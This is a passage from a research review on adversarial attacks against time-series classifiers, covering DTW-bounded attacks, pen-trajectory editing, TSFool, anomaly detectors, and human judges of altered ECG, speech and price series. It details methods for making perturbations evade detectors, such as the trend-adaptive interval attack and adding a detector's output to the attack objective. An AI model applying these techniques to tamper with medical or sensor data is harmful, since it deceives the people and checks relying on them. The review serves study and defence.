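Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the distance between two series, $x$ and $z$, after stretching and compressing time to line them up. It fills a grid in which each cell holds the smallest total difference from matching the first $i$ values of $x$ with the first $j$ values of $z$. That total is the difference between $x_i$ and $z_j$ plus the smallest total among the cells one step back in $x$, in $z$, or in both. The last cell holds the DTW distance. A value may match several consecutive values in the other series, but the matches must keep their order. The diagonal path matches every value with the one at the same time step, which gives the Euclidean comparison.

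Comparing the delayed cold-store record (3.0, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.9, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5) with the original step by step gives a total squared difference of 0.43. Dynamic time warping (DTW) gives zero because it matches each original reading to an equal reading one step later in the delayed record.

Belkhouja and colleagues prove that a DTW limit is looser than a Euclidean limit of the same size. It admits every altered series that the Euclidean limit admits, as well as others, so DTW alone does not help exclude a sawtooth. They use DTW because series of the same class lie closer together under it, which makes an altered series within the limit more likely to keep its class.

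Their attack deliberately seeks out the extra room. Computing DTW afresh at every round would be slow, since the work grows with the square of the series' length. They therefore pick a random matching path $P$ at the start and minimise the classification loss plus

$$\alpha_1 \, \mathrm{dist}_P(x, x') - \alpha_2 \, \mathrm{dist}_{\mathrm{diag}}(x, x') .$$

The first term keeps the series close along the chosen path. The second rewards distance in the ordinary step-by-step comparison, which pushes the attack towards series that a Euclidean limit would forbid. With both weights at 0.5 and white-box access, the attack produced the chosen wrong class for every input in the five main data sets.

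Belkhouja and colleagues had to restrict the random paths used to align the original and altered series. A path near the corner of the alignment grid matches a few values of one series with a great many values of the other, and the altered series such paths produced no longer resembled the original. A small dynamic time warping (DTW) distance therefore does not ensure resemblance, which also depends on limiting how far time may stretch.

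The extra room also makes defence harder. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) offers the first guarantee that an anomaly detector will keep its answer under any alteration within a DTW limit. It converts a guarantee of Euclidean radius $r$ into one for DTW. The converted guarantee is zero unless $r$ exceeds a quantity $R$, which adds up how much the series moves within the time shifts allowed. For the cold-store record with shifts of one reading, $R$ is about 0.77 degrees, more than twice the budget of 0.3. A series that varies more within those shifts has a larger $R$ and is harder to protect.

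*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, July 2026) describes the newest attack in this family, which adds and removes points in time. It targets programs that read handwriting from the path of a pen. The attack uses a network's gradients to estimate how much each point supports the correct answer. In each round, it deletes the most important point and inserts a new one midway between two neighbouring points where the points matter least, so the length stays the same. It stops when the answer changes or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. For some characters, one round was enough to change the answer.

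On handwritten digits, the edits reduced the accuracy of the network they were computed on from 98.9% to 25.5%. BIM reduced it to 10.9%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack to 0.69%. The order reversed when Tamura and colleagues gave the same altered digits to a Transformer, a different type of network that was not used to compute the alterations. Its accuracy was 68.8% after the edits, 91.3% after BIM and 97.1% after Carlini-Wagner. With 3,755 Chinese characters, the edits reduced a Transformer's accuracy from 96.3% to 47.9%.

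The attack was again weaker when the edited digits looked more like the originals. Tamura and colleagues drew both versions as small images and compared them with a structural similarity score, where 1 means identical. The edited digits scored 0.746. When the attack instead chose which points to change by the size of the gradient, the edits were more spread out and the score rose to 0.849, but the attacked network's accuracy was still 64.6%.

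Handwriting suits this attack unusually well because a drawing of a character shows where the pen went but not when, which hides most of the edit. A program that reads the pen's timing could still detect that the pen speeds up where a point is missing and slows down where one has been added. Tamura and colleagues did not test human viewers either, and they name this as future work.

Most other series appear on a chart with time along the bottom, where the edits are easier to see. Suppose an attacker inserts 3.1 after the first cold-store reading and deletes the 4.2:

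3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.5, 3.9, 4.4, 4.5, 4.5

The readings between the two edits arrive one step late, and the largest rise grows from 0.4 to 0.5 degrees. The DTW distance is very small, at 0.05 compared with 0.35 for the step-by-step comparison, and a person would probably accept the curve. But it was luck that the thermometer could have recorded the inserted value. Inserting the midpoint of 3.2 and 3.5 would have given 3.35, which a thermometer that records tenths cannot produce.

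### Keeping the true class

A perturbation can be smooth, local or well aligned in time and still change the correct label, as the altered last reading did in the cold store.

The camouflage coefficient of Wang and colleagues is one safeguard, with values above 1 counting as a partial failure. Their attack, TSFool, aims for a low value. It was designed for recurrent networks and works from mistakes that the network already makes:

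1. Build a simplified copy of the network that groups inputs by their visible values.
2. Find a series that the copy classifies correctly but the network gets wrong. Such a series looks typical of its class.
3. Take the nearest series of the same class that the network gets right, and move it towards the misclassified one until it is about to change class.
4. Add a tiny amount of noise to push it over the boundary.

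Because both series belong to the same class, a mixture of them should too. However, the attack relies on mistakes the classifier already makes, and these determine which series it can target, whereas most attacks can start from any series. Wang and colleagues describe an extended version without this restriction.

On ten UCR data sets, TSFool had both the highest success rate and the lowest coefficient. The size column gives the perturbation as a share of the data's range:

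| Attack | Success rate | Size | Camouflage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 37.13% | 1.0804 |
| PGD | 76.84% | 22.71% | 0.9938 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 69.90% | 5.16% | 0.9372 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.01% | 3.04% | 0.8788 |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 19.54% | 7.68% | 1.2010 |
| TSFool | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.8147 |

The transfer attack has the worst coefficient even though its perturbations are modest in size, so the coefficient measures something other than size. But it isn't a good measure of visible damage. PGD's average coefficient is just below 1, although Wang and colleagues describe obvious distortion in the PGD example they plot.

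Geometry may explain this. Suppose two classes are equally spread out, and a series lies at distance 1 from its own class average and 2 from the other, for a coefficient of 0.5. A zigzag is nearly at right angles to any smooth difference between series, so adding one of Euclidean size 3 increases the distances to $\sqrt{10}$ and $\sqrt{13}$, and the coefficient rises to 0.88. A larger zigzag moves the coefficient closer to 1 but never past it, so an attacker could add enough noise to obscure the series without reaching the value that counts as failure. Wang and colleagues also tested the coefficient against the judgments of volunteers.

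Pialla and colleagues checked more directly whether the class had changed. They gave each altered series the label of its nearest neighbour under DTW, on a subset of the UCR archive. Their paper lists 21 data sets but gives the number as 22 in one place and 23 in another. In 18 of the 21, most series kept the label they had before the attack. In each of the other three, EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian, every altered series received the same label, and they conclude that the true class had changed.

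That conclusion is uncertain because the nearest-neighbour method is a classifier and can be wrong. An attack that starts from several classes and has no target is unlikely to turn every series into a real member of one class, so the method may have failed on those altered series for some other reason. A better check is possible where people can read the data. Pialla and colleagues also attacked digits written in the air, and SGM changed the model's answer for 82.9% of them. The altered digits they show look the same as the originals, although they did not ask independent readers to label them.

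Belkhouja and colleagues compared distances in data sets such as WISDM, a collection of motion recordings. In WISDM, some series from different classes are within a distance of 2 of each other, while FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. These numbers do not measure how often an attack actually moved a series into another class.

Belkhouja and colleagues also have indirect evidence from retraining. If an altered series has really changed class, a model trained on it with its old label learns something false. For each norm-based attack they tried, training on the altered series lowered accuracy on unaltered data for at least one data set. Training on their DTW examples raised accuracy on a heartbeat data set from 70% to 75%. Wrong labels would explain the losses, but models trained to resist attacks often lose accuracy anyway. Expert labels for the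 altered series would help tell which explanation is right.

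## Detectors as judges, and attacks trained against them

A smoothness penalty or a distance limit constrains a perturbation but doesn't show whether anyone would notice the altered series. A detector can test this on thousands of series with little effort. Published detection results range from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, partly because both the attacks and the detectors differ.

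### How a detector is built and scored

A supervised detector learns from both genuine and altered series. The researcher runs an attack on a set of genuine series, labels the results "altered" and the originals "genuine", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. An outlier detector learns only from genuine series and flags anything that lies too far from them. It can in principle catch a new attack, since it doesn't look for any particular trace. But it also tends to flag genuine series that are merely unusual, as the simple cold-store detector would flag a genuine record from a colder day.

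Suppose a test set holds 100 genuine and 100 altered series, and a detector flags 70 of the altered ones and 20 of the genuine ones. Its accuracy is 75%, because it is right about 70 altered and 80 genuine series. Its recall, the share of altered series that it flags, is 70%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 70 out of 90, or 78%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

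$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Here it is 0.74. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this test set. More genuine series in the test set would produce more false alarms and lower the precision, but the recall would stay the same.

### What detectors catch

In 2023 Pialla and colleagues trained a small convolutional network as a supervised detector. They split each data set, with 80% of the series for training and the rest for testing, then added an altered copy of every series. The detector was 61.99% accurate on BIM, 56.50% on the Gradient Method, 55.70% on Carlini-Wagner and 54.53% on the Smooth Gradient Method (SGM), which penalises step-to-step changes in the perturbation. If it made both kinds of error equally often, it caught 62 of every 100 series altered by BIM and wrongly flagged 38 of every 100 genuine ones.

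Pialla and colleagues take these figures as proof that smooth perturbations are better at fooling deep networks as well as people. The order agrees with their roughness ranking at both ends, with BIM roughest and SGM smoothest. But the detector was weak against every attack. It missed more than a third of even the roughest series, so it was not a demanding test of the smoothest. Pialla and colleagues note that a deeper detector could have done better. Many data sets in the archive also have only a few dozen or a few hundred series, which is little data for training a network.

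Other researchers caught BIM far more often by deciding in advance what to measure. In 2020 Abdu-Aguye, Gomaa and colleagues built an outlier detector from two measures of irregularity. One is sample entropy, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, write as

$$SE(w, r) = -\log \frac{A}{B}.$$

$B$ is the number of pairs of stretches, each $w$ steps long, whose values match to within $r$ at every step. $A$ is the number of pairs that match over $w+1$ steps. In a regular series, two stretches that match usually still match one step later, so $A$ is close to $B$ and the entropy is close to zero. Sign flips break these matches. $r$ is usually a fifth of the series' standard deviation, or 0.2 if that deviation is 1. A budget of 0.1 lets an attack push two equal values 0.2 apart, which is just enough to break a match.

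The other measure, detrended fluctuation analysis, computes a running total of the series' deviations from its mean. It fits a straight line to each short window of that total and measures how far the total deviates from the lines. In one example from Kim and colleagues, BIM raised the sample entropy from 0.08 to 0.30 and the fluctuation from 0.08 to 0.11.

The 2020 detector is known for an accuracy of up to 97%, but that is its best result, not its average. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, a 2023 conference paper, that the detector gave results on only 72 of 85 data sets. On the other 13, the measures were unusable values.

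Kim and colleagues computed both measures at several window sizes and trained a classifier to separate genuine from altered series, which makes their version supervised. Over 55 data sets, the classifier's accuracy averaged 85% to 88% on FGSM and 78% to 87% on BIM, depending on the victim model. These averages may overstate the method's accuracy, because the 55 data sets appear to be the ones on which detection beat chance.

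Detection accuracy varied greatly between data sets. It was at least 97% for both attacks on OliveOil, Meat and Wine, which contain smooth spectrographs, but never exceeded 53% on PigArtPressure, which contains blood-pressure recordings from pigs. On Coffee, the detector was 100% accurate on FGSM for all three victim models and between 77% and 98% accurate on BIM. A laboratory with such a detector would probably have caught the coffee fraud that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues imagined, at least if the seller had used FGSM.

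Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's detector converts a series into an image called a recurrence plot, in which the cell in row $t$ and column $u$ shows the difference between $x_t$ and $x_u$. A series of $T$ steps therefore becomes a $T \times T$ grid. A smooth series produces broad patches, and adding a sawtooth to the series overlays a fine checkered pattern on them. Two standard image operations then thin out or thicken the small specks. These operations should change the plot of a genuine series very little and the plot of an altered one noticeably more. The detector computes two numbers from the original plot and two from each processed version, and an outlier model learns which combinations of the six numbers are normal.

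They trained on genuine series only, since a real defender will rarely have a collection of attacks to learn from. The detector ranked above the 2020 one and random guessing across all 85 data sets. They report this comparison as ranks, which don't show how often either detector was right. The detector was 3.65 times as fast as the 2020 one on average, although it was slower on the longest series. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and a variant of BIM with momentum, all at a budget of 0.1. All four move values by the sign of a gradient, so they tend to leave similar traces. The researchers left the Carlini-Wagner attack, and attackers who know about the detector, to future work.

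Wang and colleagues ran four general anomaly detectors on altered series from ten UCR data sets. The detectors had not been designed with any attack in mind. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around normal data, and the isolation forest checks how few random cuts separate a series from the rest. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a series' neighbourhood is with those of its neighbours, and the fourth detector uses an LSTM network. HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that searches along the boundary between classes. The table gives the average recall:

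| Attack | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49% | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13% | 12% | 7% | 34% |
| HopSkipJump | 16% | 11% | 23% | 51% |
| TSFool | 10% | 8% | 13% | 32% |

Much of the gap between PGD and the other attacks is probably due to perturbation size, since PGD's perturbations were on average more than four times as large in the main experiments. TSFool's lead over Carlini-Wagner is small, and the order reverses under the local outlier factor.

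Precision never exceeded 28%, and for TSFool only about one in twenty of the one-class SVM's alarms was correct. Precision falls as the share of altered series falls, and that share would usually be much smaller in deployment than in the test.

### Few attacks, many false alarms

Most detector tests use equal numbers of genuine and altered series. In a hospital or a factory, almost every input is genuine. Suppose one input in 10,000 is altered and a detector is right 97% of the time on both kinds. Among a million inputs there are 100 altered ones, and it catches 97 of them. It also flags 3% of the 999,900 genuine ones, which makes 29,997 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is correct is

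$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.0001}{0.97 \times 0.0001 + 0.03 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0032,$$

or about 0.3%. The same detector looks very different at other rates of attack:

| Altered inputs | Share of alarms that are correct | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 309 |

If a sensor sends one input a minute and is attacked once a week, the detector would raise about 43 false alarms a day. The people investigating them may well stop looking. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 10,300 genuine inputs.

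The published detectors are further from that than the 97% suggests. If Pialla and colleagues' network makes both errors at the same rate, an alarm raises the chance that an input is altered from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,000. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar set the "contamination" of their outlier model to 0.1, as in the 2020 detector. In common software, this setting makes the model flag about a tenth of its training data, which here was all genuine. If the model also flags a tenth of new genuine inputs, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct, even if it caught every altered input.

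The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defender does with a flagged input. Pialla and colleagues suggest a filter that keeps flagged inputs away from the classifier. With a false alarm rate of 3%, it would leave 3% of genuine heartbeats unclassified. A food inspector could measure a flagged sample again, which takes a few minutes and does not rely on the detector being right. Detectors are therefore more useful where a quick second check is possible.

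### Avoiding what the detector measures

The calculations so far assume an attacker who ignores the detector. Kim and colleagues studied attackers who take the detector's measures into account. They first examined why sample entropy and fluctuation analysis expose FGSM and BIM.

One reason is that these attacks apply the same budget everywhere. In Kim and colleagues' example, BIM roughly kept the shape of a stretch where the series moved a lot, but in a nearly flat stretch it multiplied a measure of local variation by more than five at almost every point. The other reason is that the attacks change more than they need to. A search that undid unnecessary changes could restore about half of the points BIM had altered, and the victim model still gave the wrong answer. SparseFool, a method borrowed from image research, needed to alter only four points. The detector still caught both results,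 because the first left the sample entropy at 0.29 and the second made changes large enough to disturb the fluctuation measure.

Their trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA) addresses both problems. It penalises changes that are large relative to how much the series varies nearby, and confines the changes to short intervals to which the victim model is sensitive. On the same example, TIA altered five points and left both measures at 0.08, the same as for the original.

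Kim and colleagues then put a detector in front of the classifier. They trained it on series altered by FGSM, BIM and TIA, so it had seen examples of the attack it had to stop. The ranges in the table cover the averages for the three victim models:

| Attack | Detection accuracy | Attack success rate with the detector in place |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85–88% | 6% |
| BIM | 78–87% | 7–16% |
| TIA | 61–64% | 41–53% |

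The paper's formula for the last column counts successes only among series that pass the detector. Its text describes the column as the share of series that deceive both the detector and the classifier, which fits the very low FGSM figures better. On that reading, roughly half of TIA's attempts got past the defence, compared with almost none of FGSM's.

The word "undetectable" in the paper's title is too strong, since 61% to 64% accuracy is still better than guessing, and on Coffee the detector remained 77% to 80% accurate on TIA. The retrained detector also used the same two measures that TIA was designed not to change. Those measures are a poor defence against an attacker who knows about them, but a recurrence plot or a neural network might detect traces that they miss. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found similar weaknesses in image detectors and bypassed ten of them.

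### Optimising against the detector itself

TIA is based on an analysis of what the detector measures, whereas Sokerin and colleagues (February 2025) use the detector itself to guide the attack. To make the detector sensitive to small changes, they first train it on series altered strongly enough that it can tell nearly all of them from genuine ones. Then they weaken the attack by 20%, generate new altered series and continue training the detector. They repeat this for as long as the detector's accuracy stays above 90%, which took between three and eight rounds. After eight cuts, the attack has about 17% of its original strength.

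They then freeze the detector and add its output to the attack's objective:

$$g(x') = L(f(x'), y) - \alpha \log D(x').$$

$D(x')$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that $x'$ is altered. The first term is the victim model's loss. The second grows as the detector rates the series more likely to be genuine, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The attack searches for a series that makes $g$ large. A variant replaces the sum with the harmonic mean of the two losses, which is small if either loss is small and needs no weight.

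The experiments covered six UCR data sets: Coffee, Strawberry, PowerCons, FreezerRegularTrain, GunPoint and a version of GunPoint that separates men from women. They also covered four architectures: a convolutional network, a recurrent network with attention, a Transformer and a state-space model. For each combination, the detector had the same architecture as the victim model.

Sokerin and colleagues define two scores, both of which are higher when the attack does better:

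$$E = 1 - F_1\big(y, f(x')\big), \qquad C = 1 - F_1\big(y_D, D(x')\big).$$

Efficiency $E$ measures how badly the victim model classifies the altered series. Concealability $C$ measures how badly the detector does, where $y_D$ is the correct answer to whether a series is altered. Neither is a simple percentage of series. If the test for $C$ contains only altered series, every alarm is correct and $F_1 = 2R/(1+R)$. A concealability of 0.239 then corresponds to a detector that catches about 61% of them, and 0.878 to one that catches about 6.5%. These conversions are rough, because the published scores are averages over many experiments:

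| Attack | Mean efficiency | Mean concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| With detector, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| With detector, sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |

With the sum, the attack's efficiency fell by 0.117 and its concealability rose by 0.639. With the harmonic mean, efficiency fell less and concealability rose slightly less. The method also improved PGD's combined score, the harmonic mean of $E$ and $C$, from about 0.28 to 0.67 on average over the 24 combinations of data set and architecture.

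The gain was uneven. On Strawberry with the recurrent network, the combined score for iterative FGSM rose from 0 to 0.537 with the sum and to 0.943 with the harmonic mean. On PowerCons with the same type of network, the score rose only from 0.376 to 0.379 with the sum.

The method failed with SimBA, the black-box attack. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that SimBA's changes were too random for the detector to find a pattern in them. If a detector cannot recognise an attack, its output is of little use in hiding that attack. SimBA also needed too many steps against some victim models. The successful versions used the gradients of both the classifier and the detector, so the headline scores apply to an attacker with white-box access to both.

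### Why a fresh detector is the fairer test

Sokerin and colleagues optimised their attack against a detector to make it harder to see, then used the same detector to measure its concealability, as they state openly. They also chose the settings and stopping point with the best combined score, so the detector influenced the result a second time. They report no test with a detector that the attack had not used.

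A concealability of 0.878 therefore has two possible explanations. The first is that the altered series resemble genuine ones. A detector that wrongly flags 6.5% of genuine series would flag the same share of altered ones if it could not tell them apart. The second is that the attack found inputs that this particular detector misclassifies. The detector is a neural network of the same type as the victim model, and gradient attacks easily mislead such networks. Plain iterative FGSM reached a mean efficiency of 0.861 against the victim models, so a similar score against the detectors could mean only that the attack misleads both networks.

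The cold store example illustrates the second case. An attacker who optimises against the detector will learn to round the readings and keep them in the accepted range, but can leave the zigzag in. A second detector that rejects any change of more than 0.5 degrees between readings would catch the zigzag, which contains a jump of 0.9 degrees.

The published results suggest that the detectors had blind spots. On Coffee with the convolutional network, plain iterative FGSM, which is not designed to evade detection, had a perfect combined score of 1.0, meaning that it misled the victim model every time and the detector never flagged it. On FreezerRegularTrain with the same architecture, the score was 0.996. The training schedule may explain this, because the last rounds used only weak perturbations, whereas the scored attack could run for 40 steps or more. The detector may therefore have lost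 its ability to recognise strong perturbations. Whatever the cause, passing the detector in those two cases is poor evidence that a series looked genuine.

Attacks often carry over from one network to another, so a new detector might be fooled too, though it is hard to predict how often. The altered series of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues sharply reduced a second network's accuracy, but in the work of Tamura and colleagues, a second network still classified almost all of the Carlini-Wagner digits correctly.

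A held-out test would measure this directly by freezing the attack and then training new detectors that were not used to train it. Some should repeat the first detector's design with different starting weights and different training series. Others should use different features, such as sample entropy or a recurrence plot. At least one should be trained on the new attack's output, as a defender would do after discovering the attack. If concealability stays near 0.878 against all of them, none of these detectors can easily tell the altered series from genuine ones. If it falls back towards 0.239, the attack had mostly learned to exploit the weaknesses of one network.

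Parts of this test have been run on other attacks. Pialla and colleagues trained their detector on SGM's output, and Kim and colleagues included TIA's output when training theirs. SGM's concealability of 0.641 is also closer to a held-out score, because SGM never uses the detector's output, although its settings were chosen partly using the detector. Comparing it directly with the newer attack's 0.878 therefore gives the newer attack an advantage unrelated to how its series look.

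The original detector is the right judge in one situation, when an attacker has a copy of the detector a company uses and has to deceive only that detector. The score then measures how secure the detector is, but it is still weak evidence of believability to any other judge.

Two of the four researchers later worked on a related attack, *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026), but it does not fill the gap. *GENADA* trains a network to produce perturbations in a single pass, avoiding the repeated gradient computations of iterative FGSM. The paper reports how often the victim model changes its answer and how long the attack takes, but no detector score. The perturbations were sometimes visibly smoother than those of iterative FGSM and sometimes easier to see. The paper leaves better concealment, possibly with a detector in the objective, to future work.

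## What human judges notice

Most claims that people can't see a perturbation come from researchers who looked at plots of their own attacks, as Pialla and colleagues did with the Beef series. These researchers already know which curve is altered and what a sawtooth looks like.

Most people can't tell which class a time series belongs to by looking at its curve. This matters less when they are asked whether the series looks altered, because they can see jaggedness in a curve without knowing what it measures.

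A few teams have run experiments with people. They asked quite different questions, so their results need to be read alongside the exact wording.

### Which group does the heartbeat fit?

Wang and colleagues recruited 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60 to check whether their camouflage coefficient agrees with what people see. They ran two studies, each with seven questions on heartbeats from the two-class ECG200 dataset.

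In the first study, 65 volunteers judged seven heartbeats altered by TSFool. Each heartbeat appeared in two figures, once among members of its original class and once among members of the class the model had wrongly chosen, and the volunteers picked the figure in which it fitted better. Of the 455 votes, 258 (57%) were for the original class, 164 (36%) were for the wrong class, and 33 were neutral. The original class got more votes than the wrong class on five of the heartbeats. On the other two, 41 and 48 volunteers chose the wrong class.

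The second study compared two altered versions of the same heartbeat, one by TSFool and one by PGD, each plotted among members of the original class. TSFool's version got 396 of the 455 votes (87%), PGD's got 45, and 14 votes were neutral. TSFool's version got more votes than PGD's on all seven questions.

The 57% in the first study is hard to interpret because the volunteers never sorted unaltered heartbeats. TSFool's result is nearly as good as it could be if they would have placed only 60% of genuine heartbeats correctly, but poor if they would have placed 95% correctly. The study also used only seven heartbeats, however many people voted on them, and seven coin tosses give five or more heads 23% of the time.

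The second result is firmer, since the probability of seven heads in a row is below 1%. PGD was easy to beat, though. Its examples had worse coefficients, averaging 0.97 against 0.63 for TSFool, but they also tend to have larger and rougher perturbations. The volunteers may just have voted against visible damage, which the coefficient measures poorly.

Volunteers in both studies chose which class a series fit best, but they were not asked whether anyone had tampered with it. An otherwise typical heartbeat with one absurd spike still fits its own class best, so a volunteer could assign it to that class while being certain that it was fake.

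### What the clinicians were asked

Han, Hu and colleagues asked clinicians both kinds of question in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019). The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). The figures below come from the 2019 preprint.

PGD left square-edged steps in the heartbeat traces that no heart would produce. To avoid them, Han and colleagues built smoothing into the attack:

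$$x' = x + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta * K_i .$$

Each $K_i$ is a set of bell-shaped weights spanning 5 to 19 time steps, and $*$ replaces every value of $\theta$ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The attack runs PGD on $\theta$, so it searches for a perturbation that still works after smoothing. The attack changed the predicted class for 74% of the test traces that the network had classified correctly.

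One of the two clinicians was a general medicine specialist and the other a specialist in the heart's electrical activity. They first looked at 250 pairs, each an original and its smooth altered version, and decided whether both belonged to the same diagnostic class. On average they said yes to 246.5 pairs and saw different classes in the other 1.4%. This is good evidence that the alterations preserved the labels. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) presents the 1.4% as readings that the clinicians found to be mislabelled, and as a sign that they "were not as easily fooled" as the network. The figure doesn't measure whether they could spot the tampering.

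In the other task, the clinicians had to tell the altered trace from the original in 100 pairs with a PGD example and 100 pairs with a smooth one. They were right 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for the smooth attack, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

This test is the most direct evidence that smoothing hides an attack from experts, but it involved only two people and doesn't support the preprint's claim that experts cannot distinguish the smooth traces from the originals. On 100 pairs, the heart specialist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%. Someone guessing would get 65 or more right about once in 570 attempts, and 59 or more about once in 23. The heart specialist almost certainly noticed a difference in some pairs, and the other clinician may have too.

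In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked three cardiologists to name the heart rhythm in 48 shuffled traces. Twelve were originals, and each had three altered versions. One version kept the Euclidean size of the perturbation small, one kept the perturbation smooth, and one combined the two aims. All three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same class as its original.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack fools the classifier "without arousing suspicion", but the cardiologists were naming rhythms, not looking for tampering. They did notice small disturbances, which they thought might be instrument noise. The perfect score also covers the versions that only limited Euclidean size, although Chen and colleagues describe one of these as having runs of small peaks that are almost impossible in a heartbeat. Scores on the rhythm task therefore don't show whether a trace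 looked strange or convincing. Chen and colleagues suggest the score was perfect because cardiologists go by the intervals between the main peaks, and most of the changes were in the valleys.

A doctor who attributes a perturbation to instrument noise has noticed it but still accepts the trace as genuine, so a visible change can be believable.

The same team also collected 9,000 judgments from 57 people without medical training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each judgment, a person saw an original and two altered versions and picked the altered version closer to the original. By majority vote of five people, the smooth version was closer than the version made by limiting the Euclidean size of the change in 81% of 600 comparisons. Both attacks misled the network nearly every time, so a difference in attack strength does not explain the result. However,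 people only chose the closer of two versions, so the one they chose may still have looked obviously wrong.

### One clip or two

The most careful design comes from speech, where a recording is a time series of air-pressure measurements. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) altered recordings so that a program transcribed them as a different sentence. They put the perturbation at frequencies close to those of louder sounds in the recording, because the louder sounds keep people from hearing it.

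The researchers recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person did 20 trials of one of three tasks and could replay the clips. The tasks were to judge whether a single clip had any background noise, to pick the more natural of two clips, and to judge whether two clips were identical.

Qin and colleagues then repeated the tasks with "robust" examples, which needed larger changes to keep working after a simulator added room echoes.

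| Judges' answer | Unaltered, first run | Imperceptible | Unaltered, second run | Robust and imperceptible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 6% | 83% |
| Picked the original from a pair | – | 66% | – | 89% |
| Called two clips different | 15% | 24% | – | 71% |

In the first run, people heard noise in the altered clips about as often as in unaltered ones. Given both versions of a clip, they picked the original 66% of the time. The altered clips were therefore realistic, at least as far as noise goes, but the changes were not quite imperceptible. Comparison with unaltered clips is essential for interpreting these numbers, because people reported a difference between two copies of the same clip in 15% of answers.

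In the second run, people heard noise in 83% of the clips that the paper calls "robust and imperceptible". Everyone heard noise in the robust examples that had no masking, so the name makes more sense as a comparison with those.

The rate for unaltered clips fell from 19% to 6% between the runs. Qin and colleagues think this is because obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. If so, a judge's verdict on one series depends on what else is in the test. Practice also helped slightly, with people doing about 3% better in the second half of the session.

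### Real and shuffled prices

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010), in *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*, tested whether people can recognise a real price chart. They took the changes $r_1, \dots, r_T$ in a real price, shuffled them into a random order $\pi$, and added them up again:

$$p^*_t = p_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{t} r_{\pi(k)} .$$

The shuffled chart contains exactly the same changes as the real one and ends at the same price. Only the order differs.

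In an online game, 78 players watched the two charts move, one above the other, and clicked on the one they thought was real. The game told them at once whether they were right. It used eight data sets, including share indices, gold, corn and an exchange rate, and gave them animal names to hide which asset each one was. The players made 8,015 guesses and beat chance on all eight, though not always by much. On the data set called Lynx, they were right 506 times out of 910, or 56%.

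The 23 players who worked in finance were right 73.6% of the time and the others 72.2%, so professional experience made little difference. Learning during the game may have mattered more. One player wrote that at first it was "impossible to tell which one is real", but a pattern soon emerged. The real chart was smoother in two of the data sets and noisier in two others. A player who had learned this could often answer in under a second.

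Hasanhodzic and colleagues suspect that feedback explains most of the success, which fits the player's account. But every player received feedback, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it.

The game is also weak evidence about attacks on prices. Shuffling reorders the whole chart, whereas an attack with a small budget leaves most of the pattern in place and may be much harder to spot. None of the experiments described above showed people an adversarially altered price chart, so they don't establish whether an analyst would notice one.

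### How to test believability properly

A good test has to separate how well a judge can tell altered series from genuine ones from how readily the judge answers "fake", because a raw score mixes the two. Suppose Anna calls 90% of altered series fake, but also 80% of genuine ones, while Ben calls 30% of altered series fake and 10% of genuine ones. If the test contained only altered series, Anna would seem three times as perceptive as Ben because she answers "fake" to nearly everything.

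Psychologists separate the two with a measure called sensitivity, or $d'$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

$H$ is the share of altered series that the judge calls fake, and $F$ is the share of genuine series they call fake. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who can't tell the difference has a $d'$ of zero, however often they answer "fake". Anna's is 0.44 and Ben's is 0.76. A separate number, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$, measures the judge's leaning and is negative for a judge who says "fake" too readily. It is $-1.06$ for Anna and $0.90$ for Ben.

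When judges choose between an altered series and a genuine one, the equivalent is $d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(P)$, where $P$ is the share of correct choices. This puts several of the experiments on one scale, though only roughly, because the published figures are averages over people and the questions differed:

| Test | Result | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, PGD, pairs | 95% correct | 2.3 |
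| Heartbeats, smooth attack, pairs | 62% correct | 0.4 |
| Speech, imperceptible, single clips | 23% against 19% | 0.1 |
| Speech, imperceptible, pairs | 66% correct | 0.6 |
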